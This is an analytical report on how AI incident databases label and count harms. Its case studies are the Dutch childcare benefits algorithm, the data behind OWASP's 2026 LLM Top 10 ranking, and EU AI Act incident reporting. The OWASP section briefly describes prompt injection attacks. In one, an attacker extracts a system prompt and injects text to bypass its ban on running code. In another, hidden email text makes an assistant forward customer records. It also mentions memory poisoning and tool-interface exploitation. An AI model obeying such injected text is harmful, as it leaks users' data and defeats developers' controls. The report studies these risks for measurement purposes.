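Extra labels can create weak matches, just as coarser categories do. The Turkish news outlets lost readers, which threatened their revenue, so a coder might add the devaluation of human effort as a second risk type. Alphabet's January 2024 filing has that label because it mentions intellectual property infringement. Under the lenient rule, the incident would no longer count as missed, although the filing doesn't mention search traffic or press freedom. Researchers would need to read a sample of the new matches, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with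 the old ones.

They should also rerun the original prompt to separate the effect of extra labels from ordinary variation between runs. Majority voting, which Rao and colleagues used to make labels more consistent, would be a poor choice here because it tends to remove secondary labels. Only 169 of the matched incidents are social system harms, so recoding all of them would be practical.

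## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal coded under each scheme

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its tools was an algorithm that gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. Official inquiries have documented the scandal far better than journalists document most AI incidents. The scandal also caused several kinds of harm, so coding it under each scheme shows how much the result depends on the coding rules.

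### What happened

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. Under the "all or nothing" approach, the tax authority set a parent's allowance at zero if it found an error, such as a contribution the parent had not fully paid. Parents then had to repay everything they had received, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The University of Antwerp puts the average repayment demand at €27,500 to €30,000.

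If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused the parent a personal repayment plan. The parent then had to repay the whole debt in 24 monthly instalments, and those who could not pay risked losing their cars and homes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials applied the label of malice or gross negligence by default to alleged fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 a year. Amnesty describes debt, evictions, mental health problems and divorces, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) also mentions children removed from their families.

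The algorithm, called the risk classification model, came into use in April 2013. It learned from past applications that had proved correct or incorrect and scored new ones on several dozen indicators. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing the reasons for the scores.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data. It found two discriminatory: the indicator, which the model used from March 2016 to October 2018, and searches by nationality for organised fraud. Amnesty reports that in one such search, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians.

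The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By that summer, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

### How much of the harm involved the model

Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits agency formerly part of the tax authority, has since studied what happened to people the model selected. Its *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) counts nearly 93,000 selected applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. They came from more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are recognised victims of the childcare scandal.

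According to Amnesty, 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021. The model therefore selected at most 29% of recognised victims (5,500 of at least 19,000), and the others came under suspicion in other ways. For example, the tax authority stopped payments to all parents at certain childcare organisations before investigating them individually.

Some victims were told to repay benefits before the model existed. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* (2022) begins with Chermaine Leysner, a student and mother of three who received her letter from the tax authority in 2012. She had to repay more than €100,000, and later suffered depression and separated from her partner.

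The agency also tested whether officials treated parents more harshly after the model had selected them. Its staff compared 600 of the model's childcare cases with 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large. Staff had chosen 100 of the files in each group because the applicant was a recognised victim. Among the other 500, 146 applicants in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group were recognised victims. When parents did not fully answer a request for documents, officials sent the legally required reminder in 71 of 221 model cases and 14 of 197 comparison cases. However, they marked more of the model's cases for manual checks of all future claims, 233 against 186.

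The agency found no sign of harsher treatment overall in a study that two professors reviewed. The study covers only what happened after the model selected parents for checks, and some of those parents might otherwise not have been checked.

It is also unclear which software should count as AI. The University of Antwerp attributes the "first bulk of victims" to a separate error-detection algorithm, which was very accurate but enforced a law that tolerated no mistakes. If coders treat that algorithm as AI, AI played a part in much more of the financial harm. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) describe a list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence, which the tax authority used to train and test risk models until 2019. Officials' suspicions could therefore influence later risk scores.

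The table separates the model's part in each harm from that of law and administrative practice:

| Harm | Part played by the model | Part played by law and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Direct, through the nationality indicator | Officials also searched by nationality |
| Unlawful use of personal data | Direct, through the same indicator | The agency kept data on dual nationality that it did not need |
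| Late payment | Direct, since new applicants had to wait for the check | Officials carried out the checks |
| Repayment demands and debt | Indirect, by selecting cases | Officials made the decisions under the all-or-nothing rule |
| False accusations of fraud | Indirect, by selecting cases | Officials applied the label, often by default |
| Distress, separation and eviction | Indirect at most | These followed from the debts and accusations |

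### The sequence as a death certificate

For a parent whom the model selected, a certificate in the style of a death certificate might read:

- **Part I (a):** depression and separation
- **Part I (b):** debt that the parent could not repay
- **Part I (c):** a demand for the whole allowance, with no personal repayment plan
- **Part I (d):** a manual check because of a high risk score
- **Part II:** the all-or-nothing rule, a law without a hardship clause, and pressure to recover money

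The pressure came from a budget deal that gave the tax authority €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by cutting incorrect payments. Advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause in 2004, but the cabinet rejected it because exceptions would slow down a mass process. Courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

A coder who followed the World Health Organization's rules would start with line (d), since the risk score could have led to everything above it. Leysner's certificate would need a different line (d), although the other three lines would be much the same. Part II matters more for preventing harm. Without the model, officials might still have checked many of the same parents for another reason. Most of those parents would have owed much less if officials had reclaimed only the amount in error, however they were selected. AI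 incident taxonomies are not designed to record a harsh benefits law, so their totals would leave out the most useful thing to change.

Discrimination needs its own certificate because a parent could suffer it without losing any money. After some checks, officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it.

### The labels in each database

The AIID has one record of the scandal, dated 1 September 2018. The current version (AI Incident Database, *インシデント 101*, in Japanese) contains six news reports, but two of them are about a different system, a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam. A person or language model that coded all six reports could attribute the Rotterdam algorithm's problems to the tax authority.

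CSET's annotators noted "financial harm and intangible harm". Another copy of the entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, lists the basis of the harm as national origin, citizenship or immigration status. This omits other groups that the risk classification model selected unusually often, such as applicants without a partner. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis of the model's results, reports that only 23% of selected applicants had a partner, compared with 86% of all applicants.

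In November 2025, the AI Incident Database entry had one MIT subdomain, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (1.1). A later automated classification kept this as the main label and added two others, loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) and lack of capability or robustness (7.3). Nobody has corrected the new labels by hand, and both are debatable. Loss of agency is debatable because officials always made the final decision, although they could not see the reasons for a score. As for lack of capability, officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases the model selected, which suggests that the model was good at finding applications that broke the rules, however unfair those rules were.

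Neither classification includes a privacy label, even though the data protection authority fined the government twice over its use of personal data. The law firm Holla's timeline, *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), lists the second fine as €3.7 million, for unlawful processing in a register of suspected fraud.

Searches of the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository found no entry for the scandal, although either may have one under another title. The OECD monitor's entry on a similar case, *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), describes a system that had been giving inaccurate and discriminatory risk assessments since 2018. The entry is dated February 2026, when the news broke. If the monitor handled the childcare scandal the same way, the 2020 inquiry, the cabinet's resignation and the fines could easily become separate entries in different years.

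The next table compares the labels. Those marked "Author's coding" come from applying a scheme's published categories to the facts above, not from the database.

| Scheme | Labels | Harms lost | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's taxonomy in the AIID | Financial and intangible harm; national origin, citizenship or immigration status | Distress, loss of privacy | 1 |
| MIT subdomains, November 2025 | 1.1 | Debt, distress, loss of privacy | 1 |
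| MIT subdomains, current | 1.1, with 5.2 and 7.3 added | Debt, distress, loss of privacy | 1 |
| MIT tracker's ten harm categories (author's coding) | Financial loss, differential treatment, violation of rights, loss of privacy | Distress, damage to reputation | The same AIID record |
| OECD harm types (author's coding) | Economic, psychological, reputational, rights | None of the main harms, but discrimination and privacy share one label | None found |
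| AIAAIC harm fields (author's coding) | Economic, reputational, legal or regulatory | Distress, discrimination as a rights violation | None found |
| Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook (author's coding) | Risk type 1.1; the same four harm types as the OECD | No harm types, but any second risk type | Not checked |

The AIAAIC row uses the five harm fields that Agarwal and Nene identified in that repository. Human rights is not among them, so the row would leave out discrimination, the only harm in the AIID's original MIT label. An analyst comparing the two databases might conclude that they described different events.

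The risk type under Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook depends on which source the coder uses. The codebook's fifth rule separates a biased decision from unequal accuracy, but no rule separates discrimination from a loss of human agency, so the coder has to follow the main emphasis of the material. Amnesty's report is about racial profiling, so a coder using it would choose 1.1. The parliamentary inquiry concentrated on the all-or-nothing approach, and its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality. A coder who read only the inquiry's report would have little reason to make discrimination the primary label and might reasonably doubt that this was an AI incident.

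### What the scandal adds to each total

The table below shows what the scandal would add to each count under the OECD's harm types. In the half-weight column, the rights violation is the primary harm and gets half the weight, and the other harms share the rest equally, as in the French study of death certificates.

| Harm type | Primary label, rights first | Primary label, economic first | Any-mention | Equal fractions | Half-weight |
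|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Economic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Psychological | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Reputational | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that every harm in the scandal counts as a harm of the AI incident. A stricter coder could apply the AIID's test to each harm separately and exclude those that would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. That coder would still count the model's discrimination but might exclude the debts, since the tax authority demanded similar repayments from parents whom the model had never selected. If only the discrimination counted, the any-mention total would drop from four to one, and the equal fraction for rights would rise from 0.25 to 1.

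If rights come first, the primary label is the same under both readings. This is an advantage of single-label coding. Unlike the other schemes, it gives a stable count when coders agree on the central harm but disagree about how far its consequences extend.

The change in the MIT labels has a similar effect. The scandal still adds one to subdomain 1.1 in a count of main labels, but its subdomain mentions have risen from one to three. If the tracker's team has also added labels to other old incidents, analysts who compare any-mention counts from before and after the change will see the count of capability failures rise even with no new incidents.

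### One incident and tens of thousands of people

The scandal is one incident under each counting rule, with the same weight as the Scottish football camera that mistook a bald head for the ball. Fractional counting does not change this, because it takes no account of how many people suffered each harm.

Counting each family as a separate incident would create the opposite problem. Suppose 22% of the AIID's 1,600 incidents have discrimination as their main label, the same share as in the tracker's published labels. Replacing the scandal's one record with 42,000, one for each family, would raise that share to about 97%, and almost any trend in the database would depend on how editors dated the Dutch cases.

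A better solution is to keep one record and add the number of people affected. A single number would not be enough for this scandal, because the available figures measure different things:

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| People whom the model selected, for either benefit | over 80,000 |
| Recognised victims among them | about 5,500 |
| Selected childcare applications that led to a label of intent or gross negligence | 3,085 |
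| Ghanaian applicants investigated after a fraud alert | 6,047 |
| Parents who had come forward as victims by mid-2021 | 42,000 |
| Children who had received compensation by mid-2021 | about 70,000 |

These figures overlap, so they cannot be added up. They also support different claims about AI. The 42,000 parents include many whom the model never selected, and the 80,000 people include many who had a routine check and lost nothing. None of the figures shows how many people the model selected because of their nationality. A useful record would give a separate number for each harm, state whether it counts people or applications, and enter "unknown" for discrimination.

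## The OWASP Top 10: from single labels to a ranking of risks

Incident labels can also affect which risks companies tackle first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a Top 10 of security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer service chatbots. Organisations use the list to decide which risks to guard against, test for or audit. The third edition came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

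Earlier editions of the OWASP Top 10 relied on expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also used a collection of incidents, each with one label. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe how they turned those labels into a ranking and compared it with the experts' votes. Both are project leaders, but they present the analysis as exploratory, not as an official OWASP document.

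### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The working group considered 20 candidate risks. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the group merged into broader ones. About 29 practitioners scored each candidate for importance. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, but the scores come from this much smaller group.

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. Of those 6,639, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC Repository. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each read every record separately and chose one of the 20 entries, or "out of scope" if none fitted.

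Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts for classifier errors, ranked the risks by how often they seemed to occur, and combined this ranking with the vote. The vote has 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project's leaders worried that a single noisy year of data could otherwise override practitioners' judgement.

### One deepfake, three entries

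Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It fits three of the 20 entries:

- misinformation, because the content is misleading
- weaponised LLM abuse, because somebody is using AI as a weapon
- cross-modal safety bypass, because the attack works through video

They attribute the overlap to the categories rather than to labelling mistakes. They acknowledge that it raises the count for whichever entry the classifier prefers and lowers the counts for the other two.

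Majority voting favours the most common choice, as it did in Rao and colleagues' study. Suppose there are 100 such videos, and each of three models independently chooses misinformation 60% of the time and each of the other two entries 20% of the time. At least two models will agree on misinformation for about 65 videos, and on each of the other entries for about 10. Voting has turned a preference of three to one into more than six to one, although every video fits all three entries equally well.

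The label also determines which entry on the published list, if any, the video counts towards. A video labelled as misinformation counts towards the misinformation entry, but one labelled as weaponised abuse counts towards none, because that risk is not in the final ten. Cross-modal bypass is one of the four narrower risks, and its incidents count towards a broader entry. That entry is probably prompt injection, because Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP widened prompt injection to cover cross-modal attacks.

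It is also doubtful that the video belongs under misinformation. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes the risk that a model produces false information that appears credible. A major cause is hallucination, when a model makes something up, whereas the user who makes a deepfake asks for the falsehood. OWASP's recommended measures against misinformation, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, include basing a model's answers on authoritative, current sources. This could help a shop whose chatbot invents refund policies, but it would not stop a propagandist from making a video.

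### Hidden instructions and prompt injection

Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions that users are not meant to see. OWASP's 2025 list had an entry for system prompt leaks. The 2026 list renames that entry "hidden context exposure" and extends it to other hidden material, such as descriptions of the tools a model can use.

Such leaks often accompany prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids the model from running code, then uses prompt injection to bypass the ban. Lambros and Wilson say that many real incidents involve both, because seeing the instructions helps an attacker write a better injection.

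The classifier's published precision for hidden context exposure was only 31%. Precision here is the share of incidents the classifier gave this label for which the human reviewer chose the same label, so the reviewer chose a different one for about 69 of every 100. If 30 of those 69 incidents did expose hidden instructions, but the reviewer chose prompt injection as the better single label, precision would be 61% if each incident could have several labels. The published figure doesn't separate the classifier's mistakes from labels that were true but that the reviewer considered secondary.

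OWASP's own guidance may also lead coders to use this entry less often. OWASP argues that the real risk is what a leak reveals or enables, not the leak itself. A coder who takes this literally would label the leak of a system prompt containing passwords as sensitive information disclosure, the second entry on the list. The guidance is sensible for developers, but using it to choose labels would leave hidden context exposure with few incidents of its own.

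Prompt injection could be undercounted in the same way, because it is a method of attack that often leads to other risks on the list. If hidden text in an email makes an AI assistant forward customer records to a stranger, the incident is both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information. The classifier's precision for prompt injection is 93%, so few of these labels are wrong, but precision does not measure how many injections were given another label.

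### What the correction for errors can fix

To correct the counts, Lambros and Wilson also needed the classifier's recall, the share of incidents truly belonging to an entry that the classifier finds. In simplified form, if $n_k$ incidents have label $k$, and the precision and recall for that label are $\pi_k$ and $r_k$, the estimated true number is

$$T_k = \frac{n_k\,\pi_k}{r_k}.$$

For example, if 200 incidents are labelled as hidden context exposure, a precision of 31% means 62 are correct. If the classifier finds only half of all such incidents, the true number is about 124. In this formula, low precision lowers the estimate and only low recall can raise it, although Lambros and Wilson say in one passage that entries with low precision get large upward corrections.

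Their full model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single number. They fill gaps in the measurements with assumptions, which matter most for the 342 AIAAIC incidents. Nobody measured precision for this group, so they assume an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 entries nobody measured recall either, and they assume about 1%. In the simple formula, each incident under those entries would then stand for about 50 real ones. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the incident ranking for misinformation depends on this group. If misinformation is among the 16 entries, its high rank may be due more to the assumed recall than to the incidents.

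Even perfect measurements would not recover the harms that single labels leave out. Take another 100 deepfakes that fit all three entries, and suppose the classifier and the reviewer have different preferences:

| Count | Misinformation | Weaponised abuse | Cross-modal bypass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Corrected to match the reviewer | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
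| Any-mention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The correction replaces the classifier's labelling tendencies with the reviewer's. It moves incidents between entries but never counts one twice, so all three corrected totals are still far below the any-mention count. Lambros and Wilson accept that their model cannot resolve ambiguity that human reviewers also struggled with.

### Where the experts and the incidents disagree

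Lambros and Wilson found the largest disagreements for five entries. The table gives their ranks among the 20 candidates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Entry | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
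| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The weighted Cohen's kappa between the two rankings is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the rankings may agree no better than chance. The interval is wide partly because only 17 entries could be compared. The incidents for the other three come almost entirely from one of the two groups of sources.

Lambros and Wilson argue that prompt injection ranks low by incidents because companies put effort into stopping it, which makes successful attacks rarer in public databases even though the number of places to attack remains enormous. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful injections were labelled by their consequences rather than as prompt injection. A count with one label per incident cannot distinguish between these explanations.

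Persistent memory poisoning (planting malicious content in the memory an AI agent keeps between sessions) and MCP tool interface exploitation (attacks through the connection between a model and its tools) have few public records because both threats are so new. This is a good reason to give experts more weight, since a list meant to warn people should include threats before they cause harm.

Lambros and Wilson say misinformation and weaponised abuse rank higher by incidents than by expert judgement partly because both categories are broad and include many deepfakes. They add that experts may rank these entries lower because the incidents usually involve harm caused by AI rather than an exploitable weakness in an LLM. But deepfakes cannot account for all the incidents labelled as weaponised abuse. The classifier gave 863 incidents that label, and AIAAIC supplied only 342 incidents across all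 categories, so at least 521 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which are unlikely to contain deepfakes.

OWASP interprets the misinformation count differently in its published list. As quoted by Invicti, it takes the high count as evidence that confident wrong answers lead to wrong decisions and actions more often than practitioners assume. That may be true, but the count is weak evidence for it because many of the incidents are deepfakes. An analyst would first need to count the hallucinations separately.

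The vote and the count also treat overlap differently. A practitioner can give high scores to both prompt injection and hidden context exposure, but an incident that involves both is counted under only one. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two rankings.

### How much the labels can move the final list

To blend the rankings, Lambros and Wilson put the expert ranks and the incident rates on a common scale, on which $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below average:

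$$S_k = 0.75\,z_k^{\text{vote}} + 0.25\,z_k^{\text{incidents}}$$

Repeating the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values shows how stable each risk's rank is. Prompt injection was in the top three in 99% of the runs and sensitive information disclosure in 95%, so better labels are unlikely to move either out of the top three.

Labels matter more near the bottom. Lambros and Wilson decline to rank misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling against each other, because the runs do not separate them. OWASP's list nevertheless numbers them seventh to tenth in that order. An invented example shows how relabelling could reverse the first two:

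| Entry | Vote | Incidents, old labels | Blend | Incidents, new labels | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.08 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Hidden context exposure | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.28 | 0.0 | −0.23 |

With the old labels, misinformation ranks above hidden context exposure because its high incident score makes up for a poor practitioner vote. If coders moved some deepfakes to other categories and recorded more leaks, hidden context exposure would overtake it even if no practitioner changed their vote.

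Unbounded consumption, where an attacker or a runaway process uses up computing resources, rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth. Lambros and Wilson placed it by the vote alone, without incident data, because they could not estimate the classifier's recall for it. They did the same for two other entries, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses.

### Testing the ranking with other classifiers

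Lambros and Wilson tested whether a better classifier would change the incident ranking, and set the rule for declaring a winner beforehand. Four models relabelled the evaluation set, and none beat the original classifier. Its balanced accuracy (average recall across categories) was 0.863, while theirs ranged from 0.691 to 0.744. Three of the four have the same names as models that voted on the incidents. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so the test did not include the strongest models available in 2026.

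They also compared the original classifier's ranking with one based on 1,200 incidents labelled by a human reviewer. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for two identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.918. For 20 entries without ties, that means an entry's position typically differs by about two places between the rankings. None of the challengers produced a clearly better match.

This is good evidence that the classifier and the reviewer put the risks in a similar order. The test supports only the incident ranking. Lambros and Wilson also describe the expert ranking as robust, but replacing a classifier cannot change how practitioners voted.

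It also cannot detect harms that single labels leave out, because the human-checked incidents have only one final label each too. As with Allmendinger and colleagues' coders, whose agreement was high, the classifier and the reviewer can choose the same label while both leave out the same harms.

The reviewer's records suggest that many incidents had more than one reasonable label. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, then looked at the votes and made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' choice for about 900 incidents (75%), but the final label differed for only 553. In roughly 350 cases, the reviewer switched to the models' choice. Some of these changes will have corrected mistakes, but in others both labels may have been right.

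Lambros and Wilson say the central limitation of the analysis is that it relied on one reviewer, the project's own author. In the only outside comparison they report, which used 46 incidents collected by another OWASP team, their classification reproduced 26% of the labels. A second reviewer would show how far two people agree on a single label. Finding out whether several labels apply would require letting both reviewers choose more than one.

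### Two accounts of out-of-scope incidents

Lambros and Wilson are inconsistent about incidents that fit none of the 20 entries. In their description of the voting, the models could choose "out of scope", and that was their consensus for 2,394 incidents, 36% of the total. But in their description of the test of other classifiers, the original classifier gives every incident one of the 20 entries, including the roughly 38% of human-checked incidents that belong to none of them.

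Both statements can be true only if they refer to different classifiers. The published data has one file with a classifier's label for each of the 6,639 incidents and another with the votes of the three models. The ranking may come from the first file and the figure of 2,394 from the second. That would also explain why three of the voting models could later compete against the "original" classifier.

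If the ranking left out the 2,394 incidents, it was based on 4,245, but if it included them, they inflated the counts for other entries. Lambros and Wilson say the original classifier put too many incidents under sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and cross-modal bypass. They argue that the correction removes the excess and leaves the order unchanged. Their argument is more convincing for the vulnerability records than for the AIAAIC incidents, for which nobody measured precision.

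The examples given for these incidents are also puzzling. They include biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors, but even if every AIAAIC incident were out of scope, at least 2,052 of the 2,394 would have to be vulnerability records. Many of those records probably describe ordinary software flaws that the search picked up because the text mentioned AI.

The label "out of scope" can discard more of a compound incident than any other label, because it removes the whole incident from the ranking. Suppose the hiring tool in the earlier example, which discriminated against women and exposed applicants' files, was a chatbot. Discrimination is not on OWASP's list, but the leak is sensitive information disclosure, which is. If the models treat discrimination as the main problem, they label the incident "out of scope" and the leak is not counted.

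### Labelling incidents with several entries

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, stores OWASP entries as a list, so an incident can have several labels. The example in its documentation has both prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs). Its release note gives a total of 7,725 incidents and shows how to find every incident whose list includes prompt injection, which amounts to an any-mention count. When the software merges duplicate records, it keeps the labels from both, which preserves secondary labels but also any wrong ones.

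The correction for classifier error would still work if incidents could have several labels. Precision and recall apply to one entry at a time, so a reviewer could answer yes or no for each entry. Merging narrow risks into broader ones would need more care, because Lambros and Wilson add the two rates, which would count incidents with both labels twice. If 100 incidents involve prompt injection, 40 involve cross-modal bypass and 25 involve both, adding them gives 140, but there are only 115 incidents.

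Researchers may be able to find out how much single labels matter without recoding every incident. Lambros and Wilson have published the reviewer's first label, the models' choice and the final label for all 1,200 human-checked incidents. A researcher could start with the incidents where these differ and check whether more than one label applies, then reread a sample of incidents labelled as sensitive information disclosure and count how many began with a prompt injection. If many did, the labelling would partly explain prompt injection's rank of twelfth. If few did, the explanation based on companies' defences would be more convincing.

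## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the category of harm determines whether a company must report an incident, to which authority and how quickly. The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name. They must report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and some medical software.

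### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

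The words "any of" in the AI Act's definition allow one serious incident to fall into several categories. The list resembles the OECD's four harms but sets higher thresholds. For example, an event that causes a minor injury can meet the OECD's definition of an incident but not the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm to health would include anything that puts a person in hospital, but a psychological illness would count only if it disrupts daily life. To count as serious, damage to property would have to stop the owner from using it as intended, and the cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

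The Commission's draft guidance would require a rights infringement to be reported only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale, although the Act does not require the infringement to be "serious". The Commission wants to avoid sending authorities many reports that need no action. The draft gives examples, such as a recruitment tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity, but does not set a minimum number of people affected.

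By these standards, the discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would probably qualify as a rights infringement. The families' debts would qualify only if regulators accepted lost money as harm to property, and the Commission's tests for property harm mostly concern damaged objects.

The Commission decides whether an AI system caused a harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened without the incident or malfunction. The AIID's editors use a similar test. The Commission also counts indirect causes. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would have been easy to find.

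### How the deadlines work

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the deadlines run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
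| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, which the Commission recommends when a provider can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible.

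A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests across borders. It includes breaches that affect residents of at least two member states other than the one where the breach originated, or where the provider or responsible deployer is based. It also includes similar breaches by the same operator in at least three member states at once. This definition alone might cover breaches that are not serious incidents, but the European Commission interprets the two-day rule as applying only to widespread infringements that are also serious incidents.

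The Act has no separate deadline for compound incidents. A provider that wants to meet every deadline has to report by the earliest one. If it learns of harm $k$ on day $t_k$ and has $d_k$ days to report it, the first report is due by

$$\min_k\,(t_k + d_k).$$

This works like the FBI's hierarchy rule in that one category takes precedence, but the other harms can still go in the report.

### Which systems are covered, and from when

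Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the date for Article 73. The postponed rules include the section that determines which systems are high-risk. That section now applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until that section applies, it is doubtful whether the reporting duty covers any system in practice.

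Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an old model. The number of systems under the reporting duty will therefore grow for years as new models replace old ones. Reports could rise even if no system becomes more dangerous, much as crime can appear to rise while police agencies switch to NIBRS.

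The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, along with a draft reporting form, and its *AI Act* (2025) announcement invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The interpretations quoted here come from the draft, so the final wording may differ.

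### A death and unequal treatment in one hospital

Suppose a company launches a new triage system in January 2029, after both postponed dates, and hospitals use it to decide which emergency patients to see first. On 1 March, the company learns that the system gave a woman with a heart attack a low urgency score and that she died in the waiting room. On 20 March, its engineers find that the system has been giving thousands of women lower scores than men with the same symptoms.

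If the system is not a medical device, the company must report the death by 11 March. If the unequal treatment were counted separately, the deadline for reporting it would be 4 April. If hospitals in three member states were using the system and the unequal treatment was a widespread infringement, that deadline would be 22 March.

The company could describe both harms in one report, since Article 73 does not require it to choose between them. The article has no rule on whether a harm discovered later belongs in an update to the first report or in a new one. If the company sends a new report and the authority does not link it to the first, one compound incident is counted as two simple ones, as often happens in the OECD monitor.

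Counting both harms also depends on the reporting form, and Article 73 does not list the fields a report must have. A form with a yes-or-no question for each of the four harms would allow an any-mention count. A single box for the type of incident would record only one harm, as a primary label does. If authorities sorted reports by deadline instead, the woman's death would put the incident in the ten-day group, and the totals for rights would omit the unequal treatment.

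### One event in two registers

Many medical AI systems are medical devices, whose manufacturers already have to report deaths and injuries under other EU laws. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73(10) limits their reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights. Each member state chooses which authority receives these reports.

Article 73(9) sets the same limit for systems on the list of sensitive uses if their providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. It does not name those laws. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft discusses how the AI Act's reporting duties interact with those in other EU laws.

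The table shows how the triage case could be reported under the Commission's draft:

| Version of the case | Harms reported under the AI Act | AI Act deadline | Harm reported under device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a device, unequal treatment in one country | Death, rights | 10 days for the death, 15 for rights | None |
| Not a device, widespread infringement | Death, rights | 10 days for the death, 2 for rights | None |
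| Device, unequal treatment in one country | Rights | 15 days | Death |
| Device, widespread infringement | Rights | 2 days | Death |
| Device, unequal treatment of one patient | None | None | Death |

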